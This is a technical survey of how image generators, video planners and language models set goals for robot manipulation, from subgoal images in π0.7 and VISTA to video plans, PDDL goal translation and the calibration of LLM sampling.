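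The image generator started as BAGEL, a 14-billion-parameter model for understanding, editing and generating images. It receives the robot's present camera views, the current subtask and labels for the desired quality of the work, then draws the same views as they should look at the end of the subtask. The generated front view is most useful for showing where objects should be, while the wrist views show how the gripper should hold them.

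Ai and colleagues trained this generator on robot recordings and first-person videos of people, divided into labeled segments. The generator was trained to draw the last frame of each segment. Accurate labels, especially for when each segment began and ended, greatly improved the results. The researchers also mixed in general image-editing and video data so that the generator would keep its wider knowledge.

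While the robot works, the generator draws new subgoal pictures whenever the subtask changes or 4 seconds have passed since the last ones. Drawing them takes 1.25 seconds on four high-end graphics processors, and the policy keeps using the old pictures until the new ones are ready.

The policy saw subgoal images in only a quarter of its training examples. It learned much faster with them, because choosing an action given an image of the near future is almost an inverse dynamics problem. Leaving the images out of most examples also taught it to work without them. When the subgoals were real frames, a quarter came from the end of the segment and the rest from up to 4 seconds ahead, so the policy learned to handle goals at different distances.

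Ai and colleagues also made many training examples in which a generated picture replaced the real future frame. They kept the recorded actions, so the policy learned what the robot had really done next even when the picture was slightly wrong. While DALL-E-Bot discarded bad pictures, π0.7 relies more on a policy that can tolerate them, which is useful when a new set arrives every few seconds, too fast for anyone to check.

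Subgoal images helped with instructions that required some interpretation, such as "pick up the fruit on the largest plate". π0.7 already did better than the company's earlier models on these instructions, and the images raised its success rate further. They also helped when a person coached the robot through long, unfamiliar kitchen tasks, and the robot needed them in one test that reversed a familiar task.

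The clearest results came from shirt folding. Ai and colleagues had recorded folding mostly on a small two-armed robot, and never on a larger industrial one with a different shape and heavier arms. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts successfully on the larger robot 80% of the time, and it did noticeably worse without them. Ten of the company's most experienced operators, controlling the same robot remotely, succeeded 80.6% of the time. They had never folded a shirt with it either, and each had three attempts and no practice. π0.7 therefore matched skilled operators on their first tries, but the test didn't compare it with people who had learned to use the robot.

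Subgoal images made little difference to short new tasks, such as pressing the plunger of a French press, scooping rice into a cooker or wiping a pair of headphones. This is probably because an instruction like "press the plunger" already contains nearly all the information the policy needs, so generating an image of the result takes extra computation and adds little.

Ai and colleagues put success on unseen tasks, or unseen combinations of task and robot, at 60–80%, compared with over 90% for many familiar ones, but they acknowledge that nobody can be sure what such a large dataset contains. *π0.7* (2026), Physical Intelligence's own announcement, gives an example. After a long search, the company found two of its own recordings in which a robot closed an air fryer, along with some related outside data. When told only to load a sweet potato into the air fryer, the robot completed just part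 of the task, but it did much better with step-by-step instructions. The generator can draw the result of "open the air fryer", but something else has to decide that this is the next step.

### Planning a series of pictures from one instruction

In VISTA, described in *Scaling World Model for Hierarchical Manipulation Policies* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the generator also plans the task. It takes the overall instruction and a starting view and writes a plan that alternates short text subtasks with subgoal images. The generator has 34 billion parameters and produces images as a series of tokens, just as it produces text. VISTA searches over possible plans and follows the most probable one it finds, instead of one sampled at random. The policy pursues each image until the camera view matches it, then moves on to the next.

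VISTA succeeded 69% of the time in scenes with unfamiliar objects and patterned tablecloths, while π0, an earlier Physical Intelligence model that received only the language instruction, succeeded 14% of the time. All the tasks were pick-and-place, and the scenes used 21 objects absent from the robot's training data, in three settings each, with three attempts per setting. The training data from this robot covered only two hours and five objects, but VISTA's policy had already learned from 200,000 recordings of other robots with subgoal images attached.

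Qian and colleagues also tested a version of π0 that received text subtasks without pictures. This comparison helps separate the value of the pictures from the value of breaking the task into steps.

| Test on familiar layouts | π0, instruction only | π0, text subtasks | VISTA, subtasks and pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar objects | 96% | 91% | 93% |
| Unfamiliar objects nearby | 73% | 78% | 82% |
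| Unfamiliar object to pick up | 4% | 31% | 67% |

The pictures brought no real benefit with familiar objects. When the target was unfamiliar, text subtasks added 27 points and VISTA added another 36. Qian and colleagues report that π0 reached for a soda bottle with a grip suited to a cola can, the closest object in its training data. VISTA's generator drew a grip that suited the bottle, and the policy copied it.

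The policy could also copy mistakes in the picture. In one failed attempt, the picture showed the moment just before the grasp, with the gripper still too high. The robot matched that position and never went low enough to pick up the object. In another, the picture showed the object already in the air, which gave the policy no precise position for the grasp. Qian and colleagues had trained the policy with pictures from slightly before or after the right moment to prepare it for such errors, but this only partly solved the problem. The policy also copied errors in position, so when the generator drew the left wrist camera's view slightly too far to the left, the gripper hit the object.

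## Generating a video as the plan

A video plan is a generated video of a person or robot doing the task. It shows where the hand goes, when it touches the object, how the object moves and how everything ends up. A series of subgoal images leaves out the movement between one image and the next.

The generator's distribution then covers whole courses of events. If e is the final scene and r is the route to it, the divergence splits into two parts:

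$$\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r,e)\,\|\,p(r,e)\big) = \mathrm{KL}\big(q(e)\,\|\,p(e)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{q(e)}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(q(r\mid e)\,\|\,p(r\mid e)\big)\Big].$$

The first part compares final scenes, and the second compares the routes that lead to each one. The second part is never negative, so matching a whole video is at least as demanding as matching its last frame. Suppose a robot sets a table in layouts A, B and C in the right proportions but always works from left to right, while half of the generated videos work from right to left. Its divergence is one bit when whole videos are compared, but would be zero if only the last frames were.

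The systems below generate a video, or pick one from several, without calculating this divergence. The robot then follows the video, including any choices in it that don't matter. Following the route it shows is worthwhile when the movement is the hard part, as it was with the bell pepper, but each extra frame is another chance for an error.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large Video Planner Enables Generalizable Robot Control*, measured several kinds of error separately. They asked outsiders to photograph everyday scenes and propose short tasks, such as tearing tape or flushing a toilet, and kept 100 of the tasks. Four generators each made four videos per task, and outside annotators scored the videos. The researchers' own generator, Large Video Planner (LVP), has 14 billion parameters. They made it by training an existing generator, Wan 2.1, on 1.4 million short clips of people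 and robots handling objects.

| Generator | Touches the right object in the right place | Correct final frame | Both, with plausible motion | No visible flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVP | 87.3% | 63.2% | 59.3% | 44.0% |
| Wan 2.1 | 83.9% | 47.0% | 39.3% | 20.5% |
| Hunyuan | 68.7% | 27.3% | 13.5% | 7.2% |
| Cosmos-Predict 2 | 45.3% | 11.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% |

About half of the Hunyuan videos with a correct final frame failed the next test, because the hand touched the wrong thing or the motion was implausible. For LVP, the figure was about one in sixteen. Someone who checked only the last frame would have missed these failures.

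The final frame can also go wrong because nothing constrains it. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Envision* that a generator given only a first frame and a sentence tends to drift from the goal, deforming objects or adding new ones. Their system first edits the camera view into a goal image, changing only the area around the relevant object, and then generates the frames between the two images. A person could inspect the goal image before the system generates the video. However, the video generator is likely to carry over any mistake in that image.

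### UniPi, step by step

UniPi set the pattern for later systems in 2023. It goes from a photograph and a sentence to movement in four steps.

1. The generator produces a few frames, widely spaced in time.
2. A second pass fills in the frames between them.
3. A small inverse dynamics model infers the actions that lead from frame to frame.
4. The robot carries out all the actions in order, without generating a new plan along the way.

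Du and colleagues first forced the opening frame of an ordinary text-to-video model to match the photograph, but the later frames drifted from the real scene. Training the generator with the photograph as an input worked better. They also supplied the photograph again for every frame, which helped keep the surroundings from changing.

On familiar instructions to place one block relative to another, the robot succeeded 12% of the time when the generator had no photograph, and 35% when it had one as the first frame. Repeating the photograph for every frame raised this to 39%, and generating the video in two passes raised it to 53%. On simpler placement tasks, using the photograph as the first frame raised the success rate from 13% to 52%, and the full system reached 59%.

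Du and colleagues also trained UniPi on 14 million captioned web videos and a larger number of images, then on several thousand videos of real robots. They evaluated the resulting plans as videos, without having a robot carry them out. A classifier judged from the last frame that 77.1% of the plans succeeded, compared with 72.6% without the web data. Like any check of the last frame, this test can pass a plan that reaches the right place by an impossible route.

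UniPi could take a minute to generate a detailed video, so Du and colleagues generated one video per task and had the robot follow it to the end. This meant the robot could not correct mistakes along the way.

### Searching over several videos

*Video Language Planning* (Du, Yang and colleagues, 2023), by an overlapping team, changed both of these choices. Its planner, VLP, assembles a long video from short clips and chooses each clip from several candidates.

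In VLP, a vision-language model, which handles both images and text, proposes several next steps in words. The video generator makes several clips of each step. Another vision-language model then estimates how many steps would remain after each clip, and VLP adds the clip with the lowest estimate to the plan. The search continues from that clip's last frame. VLP develops several plans in parallel and periodically replaces the worst with a copy of the best.

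The search greatly improved the plans. Given photographs of a real table and an instruction to arrange blocks in a line, VLP produced a correct video 4% of the time when it considered one clip at a time, and 56% of the time with two parallel plans and 16 candidate clips at each step.

Searching also changes the robot's goal, because VLP picks a high-scoring video rather than a typical sample from the generator. Some clips scored well because a block had jumped to its destination, or because the last frame hid a part of the scene that was still wrong. VLP therefore discards clips that raise the estimated progress past a fixed threshold. This catches obvious jumps, but a smaller error could still make a clip score slightly higher than an accurate one.

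The robot carries out part of the plan, and VLP then generates a new plan from the current view. The researchers tested this in simulation on tasks that took about 1,500 control steps. They compared VLP with UniPi's approach of generating one video for the whole task.

| Task in simulation | VLP's videos that show success | VLP's completed attempts | UniPi's completed attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
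| Move all blocks to one area | 58% | 64% | 0% |
| Group blocks by color | 98% | 92% | 4% |
| Arrange blocks in a line | 66% | 16% | 4% |

The first two columns aren't strictly comparable, because the videos covered the whole task while the robot worked from shorter plans and replanned. Even so, VLP's videos usually showed the blocks in a line, but the robot only occasionally lined them up. The robot did slightly better than the videos at moving blocks to one area, possibly because it could recover from bad plans by replanning.

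### Getting actions from the frames

Researchers have used four main methods to turn a generated video into movements, and the methods need different data.

| Method | How it produces actions | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse dynamics model | Infers the action between two frames | Recordings of this robot with logged actions, which can include aimless movement |
| Goal-conditioned policy | Moves the robot from its current view toward each frame in turn | Recordings of this robot with logged actions, paired with later frames as goals |
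| Tracking | Measures the motion of a hand or object and calculates a matching robot movement | Trackers, depth information and the camera's position relative to the robot, but no logged actions |
| Internal features | Converts activity inside the generator into actions | Demonstrations with logged actions, plus robot videos for the generator |

VLP's tests compared the first two on grouping blocks by color. A goal-conditioned policy that followed every frame completed 92% of attempts, and an inverse dynamics model completed 80%. One action is sometimes not enough to reach the next frame, and the policy can keep working toward it, using the camera to correct errors. When the same policy received only the last frame of each clip, its success rate fell to 66%. The generator and policy were otherwise the same, so the 26-point drop is good evidence that the intermediate frames were useful.

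Mei and colleagues describe the latent action model, an alternative to the inverse dynamics model that needs fewer logged actions. It learns its own code for the change between two frames from unlabeled video, then uses a small set of robot recordings to map that code to real commands. Both kinds of model will assign actions even to a bad video, so *VeriTouch* (2026) screens the generated images and touch signals before extracting any actions.

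Tracking can use a video of a human hand, which LVP's generator often produces. Chen and colleagues convert the hand's movement into robot movement. One program estimates the hand's shape and orientation in each frame, but its estimate of the hand's position drifts, so a second program corrects the position by estimating depth across the video. The system then smooths the hand's path, finds robot finger positions that resemble the human ones, and calculates how the arm must move to carry the wrist along the path.

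*Dream2Flow* (2025) tracks the object instead. It starts with a depth image from a camera whose position is known, follows points on the object through the generated video and converts their paths to three dimensions. It then plans robot actions to move the real object along those paths. The robot can use a very different grip from the one in the video, as long as the object moves correctly.

Tracking doesn't need logged robot actions, but Mei and colleagues warn that an error at one stage carries over into the next. Many methods that track an object also assume that it stays fixed relative to the gripper, so they would fail if the object slipped. Tracking can be combined with an inverse dynamics model. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) takes the wrist position from hand tracking, which was more accurate, and the finger positions from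 the model.

### Using the generator's internal features

The fourth method generates the video and the actions at the same time. In *Video Generators are Robot Policies*, Liang, Tokmakov and colleagues (2025) built a system called Video Policy by connecting a second, smaller network to Stable Video Diffusion, an openly available generator. At each denoising step, this network receives the activations of five of the generator's layers and removes some noise from a sequence of actions.

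Video Policy first trained the generator on videos of a robot doing the tasks, then froze it and trained the action network. On 24 simulated kitchen tasks, it succeeded 63% of the time with 50 human demonstrations per task. The best competing method reached 57% with 3,000 automatically generated demonstrations per task. Training the generator and the action network together reduced Video Policy's success to 57%, and omitting the robot videos reduced it to 9%. Most of the system's success on these tasks therefore came from learning to generate videos of the robot rather than from general video knowledge.

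In another test that supports this, the generator learned from videos of all 24 tasks, but the action network learned from only 12. Video Policy still generalized well to the other 12, while a standard policy without the extra videos barely generalized to them. If videos of every task are available, logged actions may not be needed for every task.

For tests on a real robot, people recorded 200 demonstrations of each of five tasks, using a handheld gripper with the same fingers as the robot's. Liang and colleagues then had the robot make ten attempts in each test condition.

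| Task | Objects in new places | Unfamiliar objects | Unfamiliar background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer | 80% | 100% | 90% |
| Pick and place | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Put an M&M in a cup | 80% | 90% | 20% |
| Stand an object upright | 30% | 70% | 80% |
| Stack cups | 30% | 20% | 20% |

Liang and colleagues attribute the first-column failures with cups and upright objects to unrealistic videos, such as ones in which the gripper knocks the object over. With M&Ms on a colored table, the gripper often missed because the system located them poorly. Generating 25 frames took about nine seconds. The actions come from the generator's activations, not its frames, so a person who approves the video hasn't checked the actions.

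### The 1X World Model

1X (2026), the maker of a humanoid home robot called NEO, published results in January for a planner that uses separate models for video and actions. 1X took an existing 14-billion-parameter video generator and trained it on 900 hours of first-person video of people, then on 70 hours of NEO's recordings. Over 98% of those recordings showed the robot picking things up or putting them down. 1X trained the inverse dynamics model, which infers actions from video, on 400 hours of unfiltered robot data, including random movement.

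The generator takes 11 seconds to produce 5 seconds of video from a camera image and an instruction. The inverse dynamics model takes another second. It compares frames eight apart and averages several estimates to make the movement smoother. NEO then carries out the movement. Taking 12 seconds to compute 5 seconds of movement is too slow for tasks that require quick reactions, and 1X lists faster generation and replanning as future work.

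1X tested each task 30 times. NEO had some success with tasks missing from its own recordings, such as ironing a shirt and scrubbing a dish, but it never managed to pour cereal or draw a smiley face. The company argues a humanoid body helps because the robot can copy the way people move. In other tests, when the training included first-person footage of people, reviewers accepted more of the generated videos of new tasks, but not of familiar ones. More detailed training captions also helped.

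Some failures were visible in the generated video before NEO moved. When the instruction was "pull tissue", the video sometimes showed NEO picking up the whole box, and 1X found that carrying out a visibly bad video almost never worked. So 1X tried generating eight videos and using the best one. Success on this task rose from 30% to 45%, but with around 30 attempts in each condition, the difference could easily be due to chance.

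The result also suggests that choosing videos by appearance has limits. If each video independently had a 30% chance of working, 94% of sets of eight would contain at least one that worked, so a perfect judge would do far better than 45%. Either the good videos are hard to recognize, or many failures have causes that affect all eight.

1X's account of the errors fits both explanations. It reports that the videos sometimes show the task succeeding when the real robot fails. They can look plausible but get depth or contact slightly wrong, so the real hand stops short of the object or goes past it. The generator learned mostly from single-camera video, which gives weak information about depth. To choose between versions of the generator, 1X compares the actions inferred from a generated video with those the robot actually took, which is a better test for this purpose than appearance alone.

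### Results on other robots

Chen and colleagues tested LVP on a robot arm with a two-fingered gripper and on a humanoid with dexterous hands. They compared it with π0 and OpenVLA, two models that output actions directly, and used the released versions of both without further training. The totals below add up their results for individual tasks.

| Test | LVP | π0 | OpenVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper, four standard tasks | 14 of 40 | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
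| Gripper, unfamiliar objects or scenes | 13 of 40 | 1 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Dexterous hand, eight tasks | 34 of 60 | not compatible | not compatible |

LVP's success rate barely fell with unfamiliar objects and scenes, but it still failed about two attempts in three with the gripper. Results with the dexterous hand varied more by task. It swept a tennis ball into a bucket on all five attempts and wiped a table on eight of ten, but opened a box on only two of ten. A robot hand with fingers can copy a human hand more easily than a gripper can. Each plan took several minutes to generate, and the robot followed it without replanning.

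In *Turning Video Models into Generalist Robot Policies*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) adapted LVP's generator and addressed both how actions are extracted and the lack of feedback. In their system, VERA, the robot carries out only the beginning of each short video before the generator makes another from the new camera views. The generator learned from about 40,000 recordings of successful attempts by robot arms, without the logged actions.

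VERA's inverse dynamics model doesn't output an action directly. It first predicts how a small change in each motor command would move every pixel of the image. For a pixel p in image o, a matrix J(p, o) gives this relationship. A separate program measures how far each pixel moves between two generated frames, v(p), and VERA finds the change in commands, δa, that best explains all the motion:

$$\widehat{\delta a} = \arg\min_{\delta a} \sum_p \big\|J(p,o)\,\delta a - v(p)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\|\delta a\|^2.$$

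The last term discourages unnecessarily large commands. This method completed 94% of simulated arm tasks and 70% of tasks with a 16-joint hand. With the same generator, a reconstruction of UniPi's inverse dynamics model completed none. However, a third version, which received the pixel motion but didn't have the matrix, predicted the arm's actions more accurately than VERA's. Li and colleagues didn't include it in the success comparison, so the improvement on the arm may come more from measuring the motion than from the matrix.

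VERA succeeded on 60% of basic instructions, such as "push A" or "pick up B", on a real robot arm in an unfamiliar setting. DreamZero, which generates video and actions with a single model, succeeded on 90%. π0.5, a successor to π0, succeeded on 30%. When VERA failed, its videos consistently showed the task completed, but the actions extracted from them didn't reproduce them closely enough.

VERA did better than both other systems, which often went for the wrong object, on instructions that required some reasoning, such as pushing the button that matched a wrench's color. In the hardest test, a wall hid a blue button from two of the three cameras, while an orange button was in view. Li and colleagues show VERA generating a path around the wall and pressing the blue button, while DreamZero's generated video stops before reaching it. They suggest that training one model for both video and actions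 weakens its visual reasoning. That is plausible, but the two systems also differ in other ways, so the test doesn't isolate this cause.

VERA still needs logged actions from each type of robot, as well as videos of robots to adapt its generator. It also can't infer from images how hard to push. Its inferred actions become less accurate when little in the picture moves, such as when a robot tightens its grip and the force changes but the image hardly does.

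## Asking a language model what the outcome should be

A language model can describe the finished task in words instead of in an image or video. It can write a sentence, list where each object should go, write a formal goal for planning software, or suggest several goals for an agent to practice. The form affects how much the agent still has to work out and how to check that the job is done.

### Tidying a desk from a list

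Suppose someone asks a robot to "tidy the desk". The robot gives a language model this request and a list of the objects in view, and the model replies with a list of where the objects should go.

| Object | Where it should go | What the words leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | Middle of the desk | Exact position, angle, open or closed |
| Notebook | Left of the laptop | Distance, angle, which side up |
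| Pens | Pen cup | Which way up |
| Mug | Kitchen sink | Very little that matters |
| Receipt | Wastebasket | Whether anyone still needs it |

A goal image would have fixed the position and angle of the laptop and notebook, but a robot with only the list needs another program to choose them. *LLM-GROP* (2025) gets a common-sense arrangement from a language model, then chooses exact placements while planning the robot's motion. In *GOPLA* (2025), a model that handles text and images writes several placement plans in parallel, and the system combines them with spatial constraints from a 3D view of the scene.

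The image would be less useful for the mug and the receipt. Neither would appear in it, so it wouldn't show that the mug belongs in the sink and the receipt in the wastebasket. The list includes both destinations, and a person can read it before anything moves and change "wastebasket" to "drawer". Correcting an image usually means generating a new one, which may also show the notebook in a different place.

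Neither form specifies what counts as rubbish. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (2025) proposes four criteria for how people arrange objects: practical use of space, habit, keeping related things together, and common sense. An old receipt may belong in the wastebasket by common sense, but someone who saves receipts for an expense claim has a different habit, which isn't included in the request.

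### Common sense and one person's rules

If a robot can locate the objects, it can easily check whether each one is in its listed place. Checking whether the list is right is harder. Researchers have compared such lists with what most people would do and with what one particular person wants.

For *Housekeep*, Kant, Ramachandran and colleagues (2022) showed 372 people an object and a room and asked them to sort the room's surfaces into places where the object belongs, places where it might turn up in an untidy house, and places where it would be unlikely whether the house was tidy or not. Ten people judged each pair of object and room, and a place counted as correct if more than half of them said the object belonged there. A simulated robot then had to find three to five misplaced objects in a house and move each to a correct place, without being told which objects were misplaced.

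At first, the language model's ranking of the surfaces in a room was slightly worse than a random order, scoring 0.42 against 0.46 on a measure that is higher when correct places are nearer the top. Kant and colleagues then trained a small network on top of the model's word representations, using some of the participants' answers. This raised the score to 0.81, even for kinds of object missing from the training data.

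With this ranking, the robot put 30% of objects of familiar kinds in a correct place, and 23% of objects of unfamiliar kinds. It tidied a whole house only about 1% of the time. Finding the objects was part of the problem, but even a robot with a complete map placed only 44% and 32% correctly. People also disagreed about where objects belonged, so even a perfect robot's placements had the support of only about 65% of participants, on average. The majority rule does not reflect this disagreement, because it counts a place chosen by 60% of people as correct and one chosen by 40% as wrong.

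In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) tried to follow one person's choices instead. The person gives a few examples, such as yellow shirts and white socks in the drawer, and dark purple and black shirts in the closet. From these, a language model writes a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes go in the closet. It then applies the rule to new objects. Wu and colleagues tested this with a version of GPT-3 on 96 written scenarios, each with two to five possible places and two examples per place.

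| What the model used | New objects placed correctly |
|---|---|
| Common sense, with no examples | 45.6% |
| The examples alone | 78.5% |
| The examples, summarized as a rule first | 91.2% |
| A rule written by a person | 97.5% |

Without examples, the model's placements were sensible but often not what this person wanted. A few examples improved them a lot, and so did writing the rule down. The rule also made the robot's vision task easier. Its image classifier chose the right label 95.5% of the time when choosing among the rule's broad categories, compared with 70.7% when choosing among the names of individual objects. In a real room, the robot put away 85% of 240 objects correctly, although the researchers had entered the locations of the drawers, shelves and boxes by hand.

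These examples have to be correct. *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance* (2026) notes that such methods usually assume the rest of the scene is already in order, but real homes contain misplaced objects. A robot that learned from a desk where someone had left a mug might learn to put mugs there.

### Goals for planning software

A formal goal is a list of facts that must be true at the end, such as `(inReceptacle Pen1 PenCup1)`. People usually write these goals in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. Planning software searches for actions that make every fact true, and it can check exactly whether the goal has been met, as long as its record of the scene is accurate.

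*Translating Natural Language to Planning Goals with Large-Language Models* (Xie, Yu and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3.5 to translate household requests into this form. The model did well on some vague requests, such as "Set the table for two persons", for which all 20 goals were correct. For "Clean up the kitchen", 90% of the goals included everything required, but only 35% did so without adding unnecessary conditions. A check for missing items would therefore have passed more than half of the goals despite their unnecessary conditions.

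The model had more trouble with counting and containers. It succeeded 74% of the time when it had to put an object in the box with three books, and 53% when the right place depended on a box inside another box. It also tended to treat impossible requests as possible. When Xie and colleagues asked for two oranges on the table in a scene without oranges, the model added two to the goal. Comparing the goal with the list of known objects would catch this. A person reading the goal could catch subtler mistakes, such as a goal that required moving both books when the request was to put one next to the other.

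Newer models translate goals into formal language more reliably. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood, 2026) tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in informal language. All six were correct more than 92% of the time, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%. The remaining errors came from ambiguous wording and from things the formal description of the game couldn't express. *Generate-then-Rank* (Lei and Liang, 2026) had a model write several complete goals for a household task and trained a ranking method to choose among them. This approach did better than simple prompting, step-by-step reasoning and methods based on a knowledge graph.

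### Goals for an agent to practice

An agent may also need goals before anyone has given it a task. Du, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models*, introduced ELLM, in which a language model suggests things worth trying. The model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and replies with goals such as "chop a tree". After each action, a second program writes a caption c of what has just happened. The agent's reward depends on how close the caption is in meaning to the nearest suggested goal g:

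$$r = \begin{cases}\max_i \cos\big(E(c),E(g_i)\big) & \text{if this is greater than } T,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here E turns a sentence into a list of numbers, the cosine measures how similar two such lists are, and T is a threshold. Each goal earns a reward only once per episode, so the agent gets no further reward for chopping the same kind of tree again.

In Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, agents trained with ELLM unlocked about six achievements per episode. Agents rewarded only for novelty unlocked fewer than three, and one rewarded for reaching goals from a complete list of valid ones unlocked nine. About 65% of the language model's suggestions were sensible and achievable. However, 32% of the goals that earned a reward went against common sense. The model also never suggested making a wooden pickaxe, so the agent had no reward for learning to make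 one.

The captions were another weak point. In most of the experiments, they came from the game's internal records, which a robot in a kitchen doesn't have. When Du, Watkins and colleagues used a trained captioning model instead, the agent was often rewarded for things it hadn't done. Its performance fell but remained fairly good.

*Goal-Guided Efficient Exploration via Large Language Model in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) ties the suggestions to a particular task by giving its language model the task description and the history of earlier states and goals. The model then proposes the next goal in words. *Verify by Doing* (2026) offers a stricter way to check written requests to software agents. An evaluator inspects the files and the state of the system, then marks each requirement as satisfied, violated or unresolved. ELLM's similarity score has no "unresolved" category, so it must either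 reward an uncertain match or give it no reward.

### Getting more than one answer

A single list of placements is one sample. TidyBot always used its model's most likely answer. To use a language model as a source for the target distribution p, a designer needs to know how probable each outcome is, and there are three common ways to find out:

- Send the same request many times in separate conversations and count the answers.
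- Ask once for several outcomes, with a probability for each.
- Offer lettered options and read the probability that the model assigns to each letter as its next token.

For the second method, *Gacha Decoding* (2026) includes a prompt for a set number of responses, each with an estimated probability between 0 and 1 "relative to the full distribution".

As with pictures of the same table layout, the designer has to add up the probabilities of texts that describe the same outcome, such as "throw the receipt away" and "put the receipt in the wastebasket". Having the model choose from lettered options avoids this but excludes any outcome that isn't on the list.

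Asking about each object separately can also produce arrangements that nobody uses. Suppose half of all people keep their pens and notebook on the desk, and the other half keep both in a drawer. A robot that draws a place for each object independently will separate them half the time, which nobody does. Its divergence KL(q ‖ p) is then infinite, even though it has the right proportions for each object. The model therefore needs to propose whole arrangements.

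### How far the methods agree

Repeated sampling and token probabilities should agree, because the sampler draws from those probabilities. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *D-Models and E-Models* by asking eight models for long lists of numbers in set proportions. The average token probabilities and the actual frequencies differed by at most 0.04 per option. But when the requested proportions were 10/70/10/10, both differed from the request by about 0.1 per option.

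The probabilities a language model states can be very different from how often it chooses each option. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but when they asked it to describe the distribution, it gave 70% and 30%.

The error is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, so always choosing A when the target is 70% A and 30% B scores 0.30. Across five tasks, eight ways of asking for one sample per call had average errors between 0.43 and 0.52. Asking for a list of examples or for probabilities reduced the error to 0.03. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes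 sampling more random, couldn't fix the problem, because on some tasks the model favored its first choice so strongly that recovering a 70/30 split would have required a temperature of about 17, and the highest setting available was 2. Training models to follow instructions made the problem worse.

A robot that asks such a model for a new table layout every evening may therefore use layout A every time, even though the model can give 70% as the right frequency for A.

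These tests are easier than setting a goal for a home, because the prompt already contains the right probabilities. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) instead asked models to predict how particular groups of people had answered surveys about opinions and book preferences. The table gives the average total variation distance between the models' predictions and the real answers.

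| Model | Stated probabilities | 30 answers in one reply | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |

The raw token probabilities had a larger error than giving every answer the same probability, which would have scored 0.363. With only 30 draws, even a perfect sampler would be off by about 0.115, so some of the error in the middle column is unavoidable. Adjusting the temperature reduced GPT-4's token-probability error to 0.273 but barely helped Llama.

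Newer models have this problem too. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) found sampling failures in models up to Gemini 3.0 Pro, and changing the order of the options changed which ones the models favored. In *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026), 10 of 11 models failed every statistical test when each number came from a separate call. Models do better when they give several answers in one reply because they can take their earlier answers into account. *Failure to Mix* (2025) observed that the first answer was nearly always the more likely option and that the second tended to compensate for it.

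Stated probabilities aren't always the best choice. *BehaviorBench* (2026) found them more accurate than samples for most general-purpose models, but samples tended to be more accurate for models trained specifically on human behavior. If the aim is only to find a variety of options, the probabilities may add nothing. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that requesting them worked about as well as asking for all the answers without probabilities, or slightly worse.

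Further training can bring samples closer to stated probabilities. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, reward each answer x in a group of samples by

$$A(x) = 2\big(q(x) - \hat p(x)\big),$$

where, in their notation, q(x) is the requested probability and p̂(x) is how often the other samples in the group gave the same answer. If A should appear 70% of the time but all the other samples are A, another A scores −0.6. This is the same idea as rewarding a robot for table layouts it has neglected. For a coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, a small model's probability of heads fell from 67.8% to 4.1%, a great improvement but still eight times too high.

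More simply, the agent can ask the language model for whole arrangements with a probability for each, and use a random-number generator to choose among them. A person can then read and correct the probabilities as well as the placements. The probabilities may still be wrong, and they may reflect how desks usually look or how people think they should look. Meister and colleagues could measure the error because they had survey answers to compare with, but someone who asks a robot to tidy a particular desk usually has no such record.

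## Wording the request: how much the goal changes with the prompt

A generator's output depends on the wording of the prompt, which expresses only part of what the user wants. "Set the table for dinner" doesn't say how many people are eating or what they eat with, so the generator fills in both from its training data. A user who wants the same thing might write "lay out the dinner things" and get a different mix of layouts, because those words appeared with different pictures in training.

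A generator has paraphrase instability if rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changes the generated goals. The opposite fault is producing the same goals when the meaning changes, for example by placing the fork on the left whether the prompt asks for left or right. A designer has to test for both, because a generator that drew the same layout for every prompt would be perfectly stable under paraphrase.

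### Measuring the change

To test how much a request's wording changes the goal, a designer can write several paraphrases, generate many goals from each, group the goals by outcome, and compare the proportions across paraphrases. The test should also include a few prompts that differ in one real respect, such as the number of places at the table, because those should produce different goals.

Suppose ten pictures from one wording show layouts A, B and C seven, two and one times, and ten from another show them four, five and one times. The total variation distance is

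$$\tfrac12\big(|0.7-0.4|+|0.2-0.5|+|0.1-0.1|\big)=0.3.$$

A distance of 0.3 between two batches of ten pictures, meaning three pictures in one batch would have to change to make the batches match, could be due to chance. If the generator's true proportions are 70/20/10, two batches of ten from the same prompt differ by about 0.2 on average, and by 0.3 or more over a quarter of the time. With 100 pictures in each batch, the average chance difference falls to about 0.065, so a distance of 0.3 would be clear evidence that the wording matters.

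The paraphrases also need checking. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, a study of robot instructions, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) had a language model approve the paraphrases. One of the researchers then reviewed 240 of them and judged that 78 (32%) changed the task.

### The style of the training captions

A prompt can also fail because it is written differently from the captions in the training data. 1X noticed that many collections of first-person video have only brief task descriptions, while its video generator was first trained on detailed ones. 1X therefore used a vision-language model to write longer captions for the later training. Reviewers accepted more videos from the version trained with detailed captions on each of three sets of 500 starting images and prompts.

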